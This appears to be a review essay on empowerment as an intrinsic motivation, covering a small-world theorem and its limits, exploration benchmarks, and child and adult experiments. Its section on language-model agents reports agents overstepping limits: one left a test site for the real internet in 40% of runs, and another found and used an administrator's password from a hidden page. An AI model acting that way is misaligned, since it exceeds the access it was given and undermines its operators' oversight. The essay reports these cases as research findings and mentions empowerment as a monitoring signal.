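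A defender of the claim could change the settings after a failure, but the new version would have to pass in all three worlds again, preferably in new ones that someone else designed. Researchers could also tune the drive separately for each world and report success rates with both the shared and the separate settings. The difference would roughly measure how much the designers contributed.

On present evidence, empowerment would probably do well at balancing but could easily fail the tests of tool use and cooperation. An agent might never use the sticks, because the dial already gives it something to control. The results with linked pendulums are a reason to repeat the cooperation test with one agent much stronger than the other.

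### A guarantee for small worlds

The second version of the claim is about usefulness. Salge and colleagues hypothesise that empowerment gives an agent a motivation independent of any task, and that the resulting behaviour helps with a range of tasks. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove a version of this for worlds with a finite number of states.

The agent first learns a set of skills from some starting state, without any reward. Someone then draws a random reward for every state and tells the agent what the rewards are. The agent picks whichever of its skills earns the most and learns nothing further. Let J be its reward, averaged over many such draws. The rewards follow a bell curve centred on zero, they are independent of one another, and no state is likelier than any other to have a high one. Then

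J ≥ I(Z; S₊) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

where I(Z; S₊) is the mutual information, in natural units, between the label of the skill and the state it leads to. The right-hand side is about half of this information. With the best possible skills, the information equals the empowerment of the starting state, so high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt.

Suppose there are two target rooms and the agent has one skill for reaching each. The mutual information is ln 2 = 0.69, so the theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.34. Each room's reward has a variance of 2 under the theorem, so the better of the two averages 0.80. An agent with only one skill would average zero. With 100 rooms, the guarantee is 2.3 while the true average is about 25, so the guarantee holds but is a poor estimate of the benefit's size.

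Ji and colleagues also calculated empowerment in a small grid where a key opens several locked areas. The empowered agent walked up a hallway, picked up the key and took it to the middle of the grid. This is the most convincing case for the hypothesis, because a key helps with any task behind the locked doors. But the agent had ready-made actions for picking up and dropping the key, and nothing else in the grid competed with the key.

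### Where the guarantee breaks down

The theorem sets a minimum, so it doesn't imply that the more empowered of two states is the more useful one. Ji and colleagues compare a starting state where two skills always reach their targets with one where three skills each reach the right target 77% of the time. The first has more empowerment, but the second gives a higher average reward because an agent with three targets is more likely to find a good one.

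Their comparison depends on a detail of scaling, because the theorem assumes more variable rewards in a world with more targets. If the rewards are equally variable in both cases, the two-target start narrowly wins. Raising 77% to 80% is enough to restore the counterexample:

| Start | Empowerment | Average reward, scaled to the number of targets | Average reward, same scale for all |
|---|---|---|---|
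| Two targets, always reached | 1 bit | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Three targets, reached 77% of the time | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Three targets, reached 80% of the time | 0.66 | 1.03 | 0.59 |

Continuous worlds are a bigger problem. Suppose an agent can place a block at any of 1,024 points, all within a millimetre of one spot. With a discount of 0.95, Ji and colleagues' construction gives it 9.5 bits of empowerment. But if the reward changes by at most 1 unit per metre, the values of any two points differ by at most about 0.002 units. Another agent can place the block at only two points, 2 metres apart. It has 0.95 bits of empowerment, but the values of its two options could differ by up to 1.9 units. Adding more points within the same millimetre would raise the first agent's empowerment without limit but would not make it better at any task.

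The guarantee fails here because it assumes that knowing the reward at one state doesn't help predict the reward at nearby states. In a physical world, nearby states usually have similar rewards.

A third limit applies even in small discrete worlds. Suppose an agent can choose among 100 rooms that all give the same reward on any given day, though that reward changes from day to day. The agent has many options but gains nothing from choosing among them. Ji and colleagues prove that such cases exist at every level of empowerment. More generally, their guarantee shrinks with the square root of the reward's smallest variance in any direction. If rewards never vary along some pattern of states, the guarantee drops to zero, although the agent may still benefit.

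This last limit seems the most important in practice. The theorem applies to a designer who knows nothing about which tasks are coming, but most designers know a good deal. For example, the designer of a kitchen robot knows that people will want it to move plates far more often than to rearrange crumbs. To use that knowledge, designers have to build it into the choice of sensed variables.

### Benchmarks that withhold the task

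Researchers can also measure usefulness directly, by training agents without a reward and then setting them tasks. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) sets up a standard test of this kind, with twelve tasks for three simulated bodies. A two-legged walker has to stand, walk, run and flip, a four-legged robot has to stand, walk, run and jump, and an arm has to reach four positions. All eight methods tested made progress, but none solved the benchmark.

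Results improved quickly after that. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports near-optimal performance from camera images. But the part of the agent that predicted future intrinsic reward didn't transfer easily to new tasks, so a drive's estimates of which states are valuable may be less reusable than what the agent learned about its body. *SEMDICE* (2025) trained agents only to visit varied states. They reached the highest state entropy of all the methods compared on each of the three bodies, and the paper concludes from the later tasks that this is a good objective for pretraining.

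High scores on this benchmark are weak evidence about complex environments. Most of its tasks are forms of movement, and an agent that has learned to move its body in many ways is already close to walking or jumping. *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that the standard benchmarks contain only a handful of similar tasks.

Their alternative has 51 block structures for a simulated robot to build, and some require a discovery. One of these is a T made of three cubes with 4 cm edges. The centres of the two upper cubes lie 2 cm either side of the middle, exactly above the edges of the lower cube, so the structure topples. If the robot turns the lower cube by 45 degrees, its corners extend 2.8 cm from the middle and the T stands.

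In the version without rewards, an agent plays with the cubes without knowing which structures it will later be asked to build. It must then build a target structure with no further training. Ghugare and colleagues tried four methods on 12 of the simplest structures. The best was MEGA, which selects goals for the agent from states it has rarely visited. It completed both one-cube tasks, but made only some progress with two cubes and almost none with three.

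Those failures don't show that rewards are indispensable. Ghugare and colleagues also rewarded agents for moving each cube towards its place, on tasks with up to four cubes, and those agents failed too as the structures became more complex. Language models did much better on the easy structures, which they could build with ready-made commands for picking up and placing a cube, but the best one solved only two of the 27 hard structures. Developers have since released stronger models than those tested, which included GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

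Ji and colleagues' empowerment-driven gripper knocked about three cubes from BuilderBench, so a natural next experiment would be to test whether that agent can build something. This would be hard because knocking cubes in many directions produces many distinguishable outcomes, while a stack is one specific outcome.

How much practice the agent gets on each task also matters. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) handles this well. It pretrains agents on goals they set themselves in grid puzzles with varied rules and objects, then separately measures how they explore, how they adapt with little experience and how they perform after longer training. A full comparison would also count the steps used in pretraining. If pretraining takes 10 million steps and saves 500,000 on each later task, it takes 20 tasks to make up for the pretraining.

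### Empowerment and success in language-model agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked whether agents with more influence over their surroundings also do better at tasks. They measured the influence that an agent actually has as it works:

E = average of I(aₜ ; s* | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the agent's action in state sₜ, and s* is the state a random number of steps later. In text, many different sentences can describe the same state, so simple counting fails. Song and colleagues trained two networks to score how well a later observation fits the present one, and gave only one of them the action. The difference between their scores estimates how much the action affected the later state. In a grid game and the Tower of Hanoi, where the true values can be calculated, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true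 values.

In both games, agents with more empowerment earned more reward. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting, empowerment in the grid fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, and reward also fell. They then tested four older models, including GPT-4o, on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks. Empowerment and reward had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four kinds of site.

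The exceptions are more informative:

- On the shopping site there was no relationship. Agents moved around it easily enough, and the hard part was reasoning about prices.
- On a copy of Reddit, one model scored high on empowerment and low on the tasks. In 40% of its runs it had left the test site for the real internet, where it could reach many more pages.
- In a customer-service test on retail orders, the smallest model had the most empowerment. It invented invalid commands, and each one produced a different error message. All the models were failing at least 93% of these tasks.

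An agent trained to maximise this quantity would have an incentive to wander off the site or collect error messages. Those behaviours resemble the case of the controllable toy, and they appeared in agents that weren't trying to raise their empowerment.

Song and colleagues gave every agent a goal in its prompt, so their results show that competent agents tend to have influence, but not whether seeking influence makes an agent competent. Pooled over all the web tasks, the correlation between influence and competence was a modest 0.39, though simple measures of variety did worse, at between −0.04 and 0.16. Estimated empowerment may be more useful for monitoring. It jumped when an agent found an administrator's password on a hidden page and typed it in, but not when an agent typed in a wrong password.

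### Children, adults and agents in one game

Researchers have also looked for these drives in people. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, let 26 children and 24 adults play Crafter for up to 20 minutes. Players saw a video about the controls, but no score or list of achievements. The researchers also trained some agents with an intrinsic drive for either varied states or novelty, and others with a reward for achievements. They used 13 seeds for each of the three conditions.

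Adults beat the intrinsically driven agents on every measure of exploration. The agents needed over 100 times as much play to reach similar levels. Those trained on achievements did better than the other two kinds on most measures.

Lidayan and colleagues then calculated three quantities from each person's play. Entropy measured how varied the player's states were, information gain measured how new each action was on average, and empowerment measured how much influence the player had found. People with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements, but information gain was not related to achievements. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. The researchers suggest that entropy may guide exploration early on and empowerment may guide it later.

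Some of the correlation probably comes from how they calculated these quantities. A "state" included the player's inventory, and total empowerment was a sum over all states. Suppose a player has tried ten situations worth 1 bit each. If the player makes a pickaxe and tries the same ten again, they count as new states and the total doubles to 20 bits. Making the pickaxe is also an achievement, so achievements and empowerment rise together whatever the player's motive. Entropy has a similar link to the inventory. Information gain was an average per action, so extra states don't raise it in the same way, which may explain part of the contrast. Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to how they define a state.

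Experience is another possible explanation. Most of the children and just over half of the adults had played Minecraft, so they probably knew what wood is for. Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough to analyse, those who more often voiced a goal, such as "I need meat!", unlocked more achievements, with a correlation of 0.8. The sample is tiny, but the result offers some support for a rival account, in which children set themselves tasks and pursue them.

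### Machines that make stars

A better experiment separates the possible motives before anyone plays. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turn one star into another. The first always produced the same size. The second produced a size that matched the slot the star went into, and the third produced a random size. If the three slots are used equally often, the machines compare as follows:

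| Machine | Entropy of the star's size | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same size | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Size matches the slot | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Random size | 1.58 | 0 |

Participants first had to make specific objects. When asked for an extra-small star, 46% of children and 81% of adults chose the right slot on the matching machine, compared with 33% expected by chance. Both groups also did better than chance when the machines made hats of different sizes and lamps of different brightness.

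These results show that people recognise control and can apply it to new objects. They are weak evidence for a drive, because anyone who wants an extra-small star should use the machine that can reliably make one, whether or not they value control in general.

The researchers also asked which machine people would keep. For work, 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the matching machine. For play, 59% of adults chose it, but the children split evenly among the three machines. A drive for empowerment should be easiest to see in play, since no task explains the choice, so the children's answers count somewhat against such a drive. But one hypothetical question is a crude test, because a child might think a random machine would be fun for an afternoon without wanting to use it for long.

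Empowerment also doesn't fully explain which machines children kept for work. The constant machine and the random one both have zero empowerment, yet 31% of children kept the constant machine and 20% kept the random one. Children may value reliability for its own sake, or may have expected to need the particular size the constant machine produced.

Babies provide stronger evidence. Yiu and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib. Babies as young as three months learned to kick to move it. In related studies, babies kept producing an effect while barely glancing at it, and they smiled when they had caused it but not when it happened by itself. In a more recent study, babies alternated between kicking and lying still, whereas a baby that simply enjoyed moving mobiles would keep kicking. Alternating reduces the movement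 they get to watch, but it shows them how much of the movement they cause.

Even so, a drive to learn what causes what predicts much the same alternation. Yiu and colleagues regard the two motives as closely linked and argue that a more accurate causal model necessarily increases empowerment. That seems too strong, because a person who discovers that the random machine really is random has a better model but no more control.

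Correlations of this kind can rule out a drive that predicts the wrong behaviour, as the fruit-fly recordings ruled out drives that never produced turns in both directions. To show that a drive causes the behaviour, researchers have to change what the drive responds to and nothing else. In Crafter, they could add a workbench that makes 50 kinds of useless ornament on demand, another that makes the same ornaments at random, and a third that makes a single useful tool. Empowerment predicts that players without a goal will spend their time at the first bench, even if they have nothing left to learn about it.
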